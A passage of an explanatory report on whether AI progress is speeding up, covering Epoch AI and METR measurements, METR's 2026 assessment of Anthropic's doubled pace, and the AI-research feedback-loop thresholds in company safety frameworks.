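| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | rises without limit as t approaches t₀ |

A flexible curve can match the past closely and still forecast badly, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. It fitted each curve to the data up to a certain date and measured its prediction error over the next six months. Then it added one more observation and repeated the test.

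It applied this procedure to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, which asks models to write programs that solve unusual machine-learning problems. The first three clearly sped up compared with a single straight line from 2023 onwards. Two separate lines predicted these three best, with reasoning models making a one-off jump and then improving two to three times as fast as other models.

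The WeirdML benchmark showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not concentrated their reinforcement learning on that kind of work. But the data covered only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the test could easily have missed an acceleration.

The three measures that sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics problems, where a computer can check the answers. Reinforcement learning works best on such problems, so the acceleration may be much weaker in work that is harder to score, including much of AI research.

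On each measure alone, several curves that kept getting steeper predicted about as well as the two lines, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate. The data supports the claim that progress became faster, but it does not show whether the pace rose once or was still rising.

### How fast time horizons are growing

METR revised its time horizons in January 2026, after expanding its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and more than doubling the number that take people at least eight hours. The doubling time of these horizons depends on the tasks and the starting date.

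| Period | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, expanded tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR did not test the oldest models on the new tasks, so the second number in the top row still uses those models' original results. Time horizons grow about 3.6-fold a year if they double every 196 days, about 7-fold if they double every 131 days, and about 17-fold if they double every 89 days.

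The 131-day doubling time agrees well with the ECI. If 5 points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, as Epoch AI found when it launched the index, then 14 points a year means a doubling every 130 days.

The change of tasks alone made progress since 2023 look considerably faster. Older models did worse on the new set and newer ones did better, so METR cut its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. This qualifies ErnestScribbler's finding that the doubling time is robust, because the doubling time depends on which tasks METR includes, even though it hardly depends on how long each task takes people. Only 5 of METR's 31 longest tasks had measured human times, and the rest had estimates.

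The steeper trend has nevertheless predicted progress better than the old one. In January 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured time horizon, at about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra guessed 24 (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, half of Cotra's guess with ten months still to go.

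The 12-hour estimate has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do most of the tasks. The result at 80% success was less striking, and Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts it on the recent trend or slightly below. METR has since tested stronger models, but it warns about values above 16 hours, so the original tasks can no longer show whether the trend is changing.

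METR's newer tasks deal with this problem. In the title of the November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that abilities relevant to AI research "are getting harder to measure". Progress on tasks with checkable answers remained exponential, but models did worse when they had to use judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

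AI progress on real work may also be following a slower trend. According to Naam, the length of tasks that OpenAI's models could complete inside the company with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. A few months of data from one company cannot establish a trend, but this is a reason to doubt that AI progress is speeding up as much on every kind of work as it is on benchmarks.

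### Discoveries outside the benchmarks

Another approach is to count discoveries by people and AI systems instead of using test scores. In August 2026, METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* gathered records of software vulnerabilities, mathematical results and faster algorithms, and looked for changes in slope around January 2026. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warned that some mistakes probably remained.

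Reports of vulnerabilities, meaning flaws an attacker could exploit, rose sharply. The table compares the yearly rate in 2026 with the total for 2025.

| Software | Reports in 2025 | Reports in 2026, up to | Yearly rate, compared with 2025 | Share marked as involving AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39, early August | 11 times | 46% |
| cURL | 9 | 36, late June | 8 times | 42% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342, early August | 2.8 times | 11% |
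| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927, mid-August | 2.5 times | 1% |

For OpenSSL and cURL, two pieces of code that much of the internet relies on, AI clearly accounts for a large part of the rise in reported flaws. For Microsoft, the credits attribute almost none of the rise to AI, although people often don't mention the tools they used. Some of the increase may come from companies spending more on finding flaws, with or without AI. Reports of serious flaws generally rose less than reports of minor ones. A database of flaws that attackers are known to have used grew by only 10% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while reported flaws grew by 45%. That gap may still close, because attacks can come long after a flaw is found.

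Mathematics was harder to judge. Researchers posted 743 new papers in combinatorics in July, about twice as many as in January, but a count of papers doesn't measure their value. METR therefore used lists of open problems that mathematicians had drawn up before AI could solve any of them. By August, AI had helped solve three of these problems, including the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a set of polynomial equations can be reversed. METR described this as weak evidence, because the lists are short and people solve problems on them only occasionally. On one list of about a hundred problems, people solved just under two a year from 2019 to 2025.

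METR judged that two of the most famous lists of mathematical problems, David Hilbert's from 1900 and the seven Millennium Prize Problems from 2000, were too sparse to show a trend. The latest solutions dated from 1998 and 2003. METR concluded that mathematical discovery had accelerated somewhat, but that the change was hard to measure objectively.

Many AI discoveries seem to have needed little expert guidance. In an Anthropic account quoted by METR, an employee who is not a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how the prime numbers are distributed, and left the mathematical choices to the model. METR warns that simple prompts can hide the expertise that went into choosing problems, training the model and checking solutions.

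The third group, faster algorithms, matters most for the feedback loop, and there METR found no clear acceleration. It followed seven long-running records:

- In the NanoGPT speedrun, AI had made five credited contributions, which accounted for a fairly small share of the overall progress. Records had been falling regularly since September 2025, but METR could not tell whether this was an acceleration.
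- In a similar contest to train an image classifier, an AI system cut the record time of 2.59 seconds by about 23%. Earlier records had included gains of that size.
- Stockfish, the chess program, kept gaining about 50 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. It had done so on average since 2013, and none of the gains came from AI-written changes.
- A leading commercial program for planning problems became 13%, 9%, 13% and then 1% faster in its four annual releases up to 2025.
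- The other three records, for compressing text, solving a public library of planning problems and multiplying very large matrices, showed no acceleration either.

METR found it puzzling that some fields sped up and others did not, because in January 2026 a group of researchers had used a simple model, at trivial cost, to beat the best known results on all five optimisation problems they tried. METR suggests several explanations. People may have spent far more on using AI to find vulnerabilities than to find faster algorithms. Some problems may suit AI better. Companies may also keep their best algorithms secret, because a method that makes training cheaper is worth a great deal to a competitor.

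Secrecy could plausibly explain the flat record for AI training methods. Anthropic also limited how much Claude Fable 5 would help outsiders develop frontier language models, so public contests may have missed some of what the model could do. But secrecy cannot explain the chess record, since Stockfish's code is public and its developers have no reason to withhold improvements. The flat records are evidence that strong AI does not automatically speed up every search for a better algorithm, but they are much weaker evidence about what happens inside a company that devotes thousands of chips to the search.

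### What a smooth curve can hide

The smooth record is strong evidence against sudden jumps. If AI capabilities often leapt several years ahead of their trend, we would probably see an example in six years of time-horizon data and four years of ECI scores. The record is much weaker evidence about the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, because the neutron count in Fermi's reactor also rose without a jump as the reactor went critical.

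The inputs to AI progress were also growing throughout. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about 35,000 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and in METR's original measurements, GPT-5's time horizon was about 3,400 times as long. Training compute therefore doubled about 1.3 times for each doubling of the time horizon, and companies were hiring more researchers too. Such a trend cannot show what would happen if compute and staff stopped growing, which is what the threshold question is about.

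Changes in inputs can also hide a speedup. Growth in sales of AI chips has slowed since 2023. If that slowed progress while AI's help sped it up, the two effects could cancel out and leave a straight line.

An average hides differences between skills. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had an ECI of 166, the highest at the time. But it scored 170 on mathematics alone and 164 on software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. On the trend since 2024, the 6-point gap between Astra's two scores equals about five months of progress. A model could improve suddenly at one skill with little change in its overall index, as with the abilities that appear abruptly during training runs. A jump in the skills that AI research needs would matter more to the feedback loop than the average.

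The early part of an accelerating curve is also hard to tell from a straight line. If the pace of the ECI had risen steadily from 10 points a year in September 2024 to 18 in June 2026, an 80% increase, the curve would have strayed from the best straight line by only about 1.2 points. Actual models were up to 2.2 points from the line. The pace was nearly the same in both halves of that period, so an increase that large is unlikely, but a smaller one could easily have gone unnoticed.

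METR found that an exponential fitted its time horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. That comparison cannot rule out a hyperbola that became visible later. A slowdown is also hard to predict from early data. METR did not fit an S-curve, because the first half of one looks like an exponential, so tiny changes in the early data can move the predicted ceiling enormously.

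### What could explain a break

The 2024 break almost certainly did not come from AI doing AI research. In early 2025, AI slowed down the experienced developers in METR's trial and wrote only a few percent of Anthropic's code. Help on that scale could not have nearly doubled the whole industry's pace a year earlier.

Reinforcement learning is a much better candidate, but within a few months companies expanded it, trained models to reason at length before answering, and gave them more computing power to do so. Epoch AI does not try to separate the effects of these changes. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, attributes some of the recent speed-up to progress becoming easier, as with reinforcement learning, rather than to an increase in research effort. A field that finds a productive new method can speed up even without feedback from AI helping to build its successors.

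Such an acceleration may not last. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* argues that companies could expand reinforcement learning very quickly because it started as a small part of their training budgets. Once it takes up a large part, it can grow only as fast as the budget. The essay forecast that progress would return to its older pace in 2026 or 2027. The ECI showed no such slowdown up to June 2026.

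A single strong model can have simpler causes than AI speeding up AI research. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Todd considered four explanations for its results. They might be a fluke. Anthropic might have done an unusually large training run, since the model cost about five times as much to use, which suggests it was about five times as big. AI might have learned general planning and error-correction skills, which would carry over from tasks that take weeks to tasks that take months. Or AI might have made Anthropic's researchers much more productive. Todd thought the first two most likely.

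These explanations imply different things about later models. If the result was a fluke, later scores should return to the old trend line. If it came from one exceptionally large training run, the company got gains early that it would otherwise have made later, so its next models should improve more slowly for a while. If AI is speeding up research, the pace of improvement should stay high and probably keep rising. Todd suggested watching whether the next one or two big releases were also above the ECI trend. Claude Fable 5, released in June, was half a point above it, well within the usual scatter. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released a month later, was about two points below it.

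Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 174 in November, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*. The trend fitted to models up to June had predicted about 168 for that date, so the model was roughly five months ahead of the trend. Its score was almost exactly at the top of Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval of about 164 to 174. By chance, about one model in twenty should score above such an interval.

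Some of the gap may come from changes in the index. Epoch AI changed how it calculates scores at about the same time, which moved stronger models' scores by only about one point on average. But GPT-6 Astra scores 166 in Lee's analysis and 169 in the newsletter, and that 3-point difference is half the distance between Fable 5.2 and the trend. Bogaart and colleagues call the result notable but "just one data point", and say that AI's contributions to research could accelerate progress.

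## The speed-up measured at Anthropic in 2026

In an assessment dated November 5, 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and that AI was probably the main reason. Anthropic let METR's staff examine internal records, which gave them better evidence of AI's role than public test scores could. Those scores can show that a company's models are improving quickly, but not how much AI helped to build them.

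### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews with employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic also gave them measures of progress in pretraining and reinforcement learning, its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data.

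Internal records let METR date an unreleased model by the day most Anthropic employees got access to it. But Brinsa reports that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on scores that Anthropic supplied.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose when a redaction affected its conclusions. The redactions covered most of the key evidence, including intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Outsiders would need much of this evidence to estimate r for a leading AI company.

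Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. METR reported his argument without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". METR also says that much of even the full evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain too.

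Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safer, before METR had reached a conclusion on it. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work.

### About twice the earlier pace

METR's main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. On METR's graph, the later trend is about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier trend of about 15. Anthropic's models therefore gained about as much in the year to October 2026 as in the two years before it.

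The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty about which models to include and how to build the index. When METR changed such choices, including its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well, so the published scores don't rule out that Anthropic had barely sped up.

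When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offers two possible reasons for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, which would exaggerate the later improvement. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

METR's overall estimate of about 2 also draws on the evidence that Anthropic redacted. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or to 3, and not everyone on its team agreed with the estimate. Readers who trust METR's judgment have good reason to think that Anthropic sped up substantially, but the published numbers alone are weaker evidence, because the factor of 1.9 depends on choices that the data does not settle.

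### How METR divided the credit

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up as of October 2026. If the pace had doubled, it would have risen by about 20% without AI. If the pace had risen only 1.3-fold, AI would have added about a quarter of the old pace, and if it had tripled, AI would have added 1.6 times the old pace. METR's uncertainty about the size of the speed-up therefore matters as much as its uncertainty about AI's share of it.

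METR reached this figure partly by ruling out bigger training runs as the explanation, because it was confident that training compute had not started growing faster. But it thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025, when the speed-up began. According to Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this assessment, METR thinks AI is probably the main reason progress has stayed fast, whatever started the speed-up. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for this view.

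Anthropic's staff did not agree on the cause either. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI's help they now tried far more. But according to *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, two of the eleven researchers METR quoted mentioned hiring. One called it the biggest factor and the other put it among the top two. Another researcher favored an explanation that was unrelated to AI and that Anthropic redacted.

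AI was mostly helping people rather than replacing them. METR understood that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of model training, but researchers described signs that this could come soon. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR also found no bottlenecks, such as a shortage of compute or data, holding back Anthropic's progress.

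Without bottlenecks, the acceleration could compound, because faster progress would produce models that help even more. But a doubled pace does not show that this is happening, because a sudden increase in research labour can double the pace even if r is below 1. METR's main analysis compares two paces, so it cannot show whether the second is still rising.

### A jump or a steeper slope

Six months after METR's comparison date, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. It was the first of a new family of models and scored far above its predecessors, so some readers suspected a single large jump rather than a lasting speed-up.

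*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview's results, had already raised this possibility, citing leaked information that the model belonged to a new tier, larger than Anthropic's earlier Opus models. It also suggested that Anthropic may optimise its models more for its own benchmarks, which would inflate their scores compared with independent tests.

The public models alone fit this account reasonably well. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, accepts that they could show a single jump at Mythos, with the same pace before and after it, but argues that the unreleased models in METR's data rule this out, since they continue along the steeper line. METR also thought that these newer models made a lasting change more plausible than a single jump. Including them raised Anthropic's earlier published estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

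A jump combined with a smaller change of slope is harder to dismiss. dprkay redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos and found that the new line matched the data quite well if its slope after the jump was 1.63 times the earlier one. The ratio was 1.69 when the steeper slope started ten weeks after employees first got an early version of Mythos Preview, which allowed time for the model to affect research.

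| Analysis of AECI scores | Later pace divided by earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| METR's alternative choices | 1.1–2.9 |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| dprkay, jump at Mythos and new slope | 1.63 |
| dprkay, jump at Mythos, new slope ten weeks later | 1.69 |

These accounts are difficult to separate with one year of data. Suppose the index had been rising by 15 points a year. A pace 1.9 times as fast would add 28.5 points in the next year. A one-time jump of 4 points, followed by a pace 1.63 times as fast as the original, would add almost the same amount. The difference would appear only in the year after that, when the index would rise another 28.5 points under the first account and about 24.5 under the second.

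METR's finding about training compute is evidence against the simplest explanation for the jump, that Anthropic just trained a much bigger model. But it doesn't explain why Mythos Preview was so much better than Claude Opus 4.7, another model from the same period. Anthropic may have trained Mythos Preview with about as much compute as its trend implied and used unusually little for Opus 4.7, which would allow a large gap between the two models even if the trend in compute was steady.

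The Opus models have since been catching up, gaining about 35 points a year compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. If this continued, Opus would soon overtake Mythos. dprkay suggests that Anthropic may be using Mythos models to train the smaller ones, which would produce a temporary burst of progress. dprkay favors the interpretation that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached 2 times only recently. That would be stronger evidence of a compounding loop than a single change of slope, but dprkay warns that the whole pattern could be noise because the scores have large error bars.

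### A late arrival of reasoning training

The blogger nostalgebraist proposed a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* in November 2026. On this view, the industry-wide acceleration of 2024 was a speed-up at OpenAI, whose models then set most of the records. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. Anthropic may simply have gotten the benefits of large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI.

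This would explain why the pace of the whole industry has not quadrupled. Each company sped up once, and Anthropic's later speed-up let it catch up with OpenAI and then take the lead. It could also help explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes every developer, since the comparison period would already include OpenAI's earlier speed-up.

Much of this is compatible with METR's view that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025. METR and nostalgebraist disagree about why progress was still fast a year later. AI was doing far more of the work at Anthropic in 2026 than at OpenAI in 2024, so similar changes in pace could have different causes. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's index should keep rising along a straight line, as OpenAI's did after 2024, until the gains from reinforcement learning run out. If AI's help is compounding, the line should get steeper. The evidence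 METR used to choose between these explanations is still not public, so nostalgebraist's argument is one of the best objections to the 80% figure.

### The computing power behind the research

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but research also uses compute to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers suddenly become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips, since extra ideas are worth little if nobody can test them. Tadepalli uses an equation from Ryan Greenblatt:

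$$\text{software progress} \propto L^{0.55} \times K^{0.45}$$

Here L is research labour and K is research compute. Tripling labour alone speeds up software progress by a factor of about 1.8, and tripling both speeds it up by a factor of 3. If Anthropic increased both by the same proportion, labour would account for 55% of the speed-up on a logarithmic scale and compute for 45%. Multiplying METR's 80% by this 55% reduces AI labour's share to about 44%. Tadepalli also puts AI's share below half once growth in research compute is included, and says that this conclusion does not depend on the exact equation.

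Anthropic could probably afford the extra chips. Todd noted earlier in 2026 that its revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold for OpenAI. But Tadepalli reasons from Anthropic's incentives, and outsiders do not know how much its research compute actually grew.

If Tadepalli is right, the uplift to Anthropic's researchers needed to explain the doubled pace is smaller than in Cotra's calculation, which assumes no extra compute for experiments. With Greenblatt's exponents, tripling the rate of algorithmic improvement takes about 7.4 times the labour if research compute stays on its old path, but only three times if compute grows in proportion to labour.

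If a company buys more chips because its AI researchers can use them, it has sped up because of AI in the ordinary sense. But the part of the speed-up that came from the extra chips does not count towards self-sustaining acceleration. Tadepalli also concludes that the argument favours regulations that restrict research compute.

### A comparison with OpenAI

If AI had nearly doubled the pace at Anthropic, OpenAI should have seen a similar speed-up, since its models are not far behind. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, looked for this in data that OpenAI published about its own research in November. Researchers' use of coding tools and tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, had risen by about 900% since July. Lines of code per contributor had grown about eightfold, but experiments per researcher had almost levelled out.

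Grendel1209 takes this as evidence against METR's conclusion, unless OpenAI is following an entirely different strategy. The flat number of experiments fits the idea that computing power limits research, in which case more AI labour would mostly produce more code, not more tests of ideas. But researchers could also be running larger or better-chosen experiments, which a count would not show. Both results can be correct, because the data covers activity inside OpenAI, whereas METR compared the capabilities of finished models.

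The cost of using so much AI may become a limit too. dprkay notes that OpenAI's heaviest users doubled their spending on tokens between July 10 and August 15, when a researcher at the 90th percentile was using $7,500 worth a day. Even if the real cost to OpenAI is a tenth of that, dprkay thinks the company can afford only a few more doublings. Cheaper models would postpone the problem.

### What the tests leave out

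METR warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. This makes capability hard to estimate because the ECI's formula turns small differences between high scores into large differences in capability. On a given benchmark, an increase from 95% to 98% raises a model's estimated capability almost eight times as much as an increase from 50% to 53%. A few badly written questions can therefore substantially change the estimated capability of the strongest models, which determine the recent slope.

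Saturation can also hide progress, if new models are much better than their predecessors but there are too few harder questions to measure the improvement. It therefore makes the factor of 1.9 less certain, but doesn't clearly show that it is too high or too low. Benchmark developers can add harder tests, but they tend to design them around the abilities of current models, and companies tend to train models for current tests. dprkay suggests that this could push the index towards straight lines whatever the true shape of progress.

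METR limits its conclusion to "well-specified tasks", those that a computer or a language model can grade. The acceleration might be much weaker in messier work, and METR lists this as one way it could be overstating its finding. This limitation is particularly important for the feedback loop because deciding which experiment to run next is hard to grade, and Kinniment and colleagues found that models still did worse when a task needed judgment. If models improve twice as fast at well-specified tasks but their research judgment improves at its old rate, judgment will increasingly hold back the loop.

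METR also lists reasons the true speed-up could be higher than its estimate, such as AI being closer to automating more of the research.

### The stock market listing

METR published its assessment while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Chan and Huamani reported that the listing could be the largest in history and that the company planned it for later in November. Investors may pay more for a company whose products are improving twice as fast as before, so Anthropic has a motive to encourage that conclusion. It also has a commercial reason to hide the methods behind its progress, and it cited that reason for the redactions.

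METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic controlled what evidence METR received and could refuse individual requests. METR noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. That pressure is a reason for caution about any outside evaluation that depends on a company's cooperation, whether or not the company is close to going public.

Anthropic's own statements are hard to explain as simple exaggeration. In August, it put the speed-up below 2, and METR later concluded that Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly in an essay on September 12. He also supported placing outside evaluators inside leading companies and named METR as a suitable one. A faster pace can attract both investors and regulators, and by then Anthropic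 had its own policy on what counted as a dramatic acceleration.

### From "not yet" to "may imminently"

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has included a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" since July 2026. Cotra describes two conditions for crossing it. The first is that Anthropic observes or expects progress in overall capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. The second is that the speed-up is plausibly due to AI automating the research, and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

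The policy addresses METR's objection that Anthropic, in its February 2026 risk report, had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI had fully automated research. The table of contents of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automating AI research and development.

In the public version of the August report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of 2. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had become less confident about this because its most concrete tests of research tasks had begun to saturate. In the private version that METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But it also said it was plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded 2.

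METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have told the public more than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models it had on July 15 were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which it calls an early-warning threshold. These judgments can both be right because an early-warning threshold is meant to be crossed before the risk becomes high.

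In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic has already met it. The answer is less clear than a comparison of 1.9 with 2 suggests, for two reasons.

METR's baseline differs from the one in Anthropic's policy. METR compared the recent pace with Anthropic's average from March 2024 to October 2025, which it says may have been an unusually slow period for the company. The policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI made much difference. If that rate was 10% above METR's baseline, a speed-up factor of 1.9 would fall to about 1.7.

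Crossing the threshold also depends on how much of the speed-up AI caused. METR's best guesses are that the pace doubled and would have risen to 1.2 times the old pace without AI, which would mean AI multiplied it by about 1.7. That is enough if AI must plausibly explain most of the doubling, but not if it must explain all of it. The word "plausibly" sets a low standard of proof. This suits an early warning, because a company that waited for certainty might not learn that it had crossed the threshold until the next generation of models had taken over more of the research.

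### Thresholds at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines two levels for AI that improves AI. A model reaches the "High" level, which requires stronger security, if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The "Critical" level covers an AI agent that is better than human research scientists, or a sustained speed-up in which OpenAI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. At that level, OpenAI committed to halting further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

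A doubled pace would be far below OpenAI's threshold of a fivefold speed-up, but a company short of computing power could reach the "High" level well before its pace doubled.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets one level at which AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. The previous version gave a doubling of that rate as an example. A higher level applies when AI can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a similar cost. The framework recommends stronger protection against model theft at each level. It also calls for a risk review before Google releases such a model, and extends this to large-scale use inside the company, where a model could speed up AI research without ever being sold.

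## Estimates and forecasts for the whole loop

METR measured how much faster one company was improving its models. Whether that speed-up can sustain itself depends on every step in the feedback loop. Researchers have tried to estimate the strength of the whole loop by combining figures for the individual steps, and forecasters have guessed the outcome directly.

### How the links combine

An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues show that a loop's strength is the product of the elasticities along it. Suppose 1% more algorithmic efficiency makes models 2% more capable, and 1% more capability makes algorithms improve 0.3% faster. The loop's strength is then 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. Because the elasticities are multiplied, a low one reduces the strength of the whole loop, and an elasticity of zero reduces it to zero.

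Parallel loops add up. Algorithmic efficiency affects its own improvement directly, because past discoveries change how hard the next ones are to find. It also works through AI's capabilities, which Cunningham and colleagues call the core feedback loop. With C for capability and a dot for the speed of improvement, progress speeds itself up if

$$\underbrace{\varepsilon_{\dot A,A}}_{\text{direct effect}} + \underbrace{\varepsilon_{C,A}\times\varepsilon_{\dot A,C}}_{\text{core feedback loop}} > 1$$

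In Jones's equation, the direct effect is 1 − β, which is 0.5 if β is 0.5. Adding a core loop with a strength of 0.6 brings the total to 1.1, and progress accelerates, while a strength of 0.4 brings it to only 0.9, and growth slows.

More capable AI also earns money, which pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues include these economic loops in a larger model but expect them to be slower, so their main estimate covers only software. It therefore understates the feedback at a company whose revenue is growing quickly.

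### What one point of capability is worth

To put numbers on the core loop, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into three factors whose product must exceed 1:

- **The return to research.** This is r, which they put at 1.
- **The effect of better algorithms on capability.** Multiplying training compute by about 2.7 raises a model's ECI by 6.5 points. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect, so tripling efficiency adds about 7 points.
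- **The effect of capability on research.** This is the increase in research effort from one more ECI point. They found almost no direct evidence about it, so they worked out how large it would have to be.

With a return of 1, research effort has to triple whenever efficiency triples, or the pace will drop. The 7 extra ECI points therefore have to triple research effort, so each point has to raise it by roughly 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

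For comparison, they roughly estimated the actual gain. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold uplift from Claude by then. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, while reaching the threshold would have taken a roughly tenfold gain.

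Cunningham and colleagues think even 9% is probably too high, because the staff probably overestimated. The fourfold figure also covers only labour, and research needs computing power as well. If labour and computing power count equally, a fourfold gain in labour only doubles research effort, which works out to about 4% per point rather than 9%.

But the return could have risen recently even if it averages 9% over the 16 points. If productivity had doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last 4, each of the last 4 would have added about 19%. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They don't rule out that the return will soon pass the threshold.

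Later polls at Anthropic do not clearly show such a rise. The typical answer rose from about 4 in March 2026 to about 12 in October, while the company's internal index was rising by about 29 points a year. The answer therefore tripled over about 17 points, a gain of 7% per point. The polls are rough evidence, and a point on Anthropic's index may not equal a point on the public one. Still, uplift may have grown mostly because the models improved quickly, rather than because each improvement had a larger effect.

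The threshold is uncertain too. It would fall to about 10% per point if the return to research were 1.5, and rise to about 22% if the return were 0.7. The 6.5-point figure comes from the effect of compute, and would be wrong for algorithms that work well only in very large training runs. In an extreme example from Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms stop helping once compute stops growing.

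Cunningham and colleagues also describe another way to estimate the gain per point. Older data suggests that raising a model's ECI by one point is worth about as much as running 15–30% more copies of it. If a company divides its budget efficiently, the gain in research effort is this 15–30% multiplied by the share of research spending that goes to running AI models as researchers. That share would have to be at least half to reach the threshold. No company publishes it, but Cunningham and colleagues think companies still spend little on this compared with staff and experiments.

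Even if the loop crosses the threshold, progress might accelerate only in some areas. The core loop needs only the abilities that help AI find better algorithms. Progress in those abilities, and in programming and mathematics, could keep accelerating while progress on work that is harder to check stayed slow.

### Why cheaper AI and smarter AI feed back differently

Cunningham and colleagues use a single number for capability. In Tadepalli's model, AI has to become both smarter, so it can do more of the research tasks, and cheaper to run.

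Tasks that only people can do put a ceiling on research, and smarter AI raises it. If AI can do a share α of the tasks and the number of people is fixed, even unlimited AI labour can raise research output at most by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/(1-\sigma)}$$

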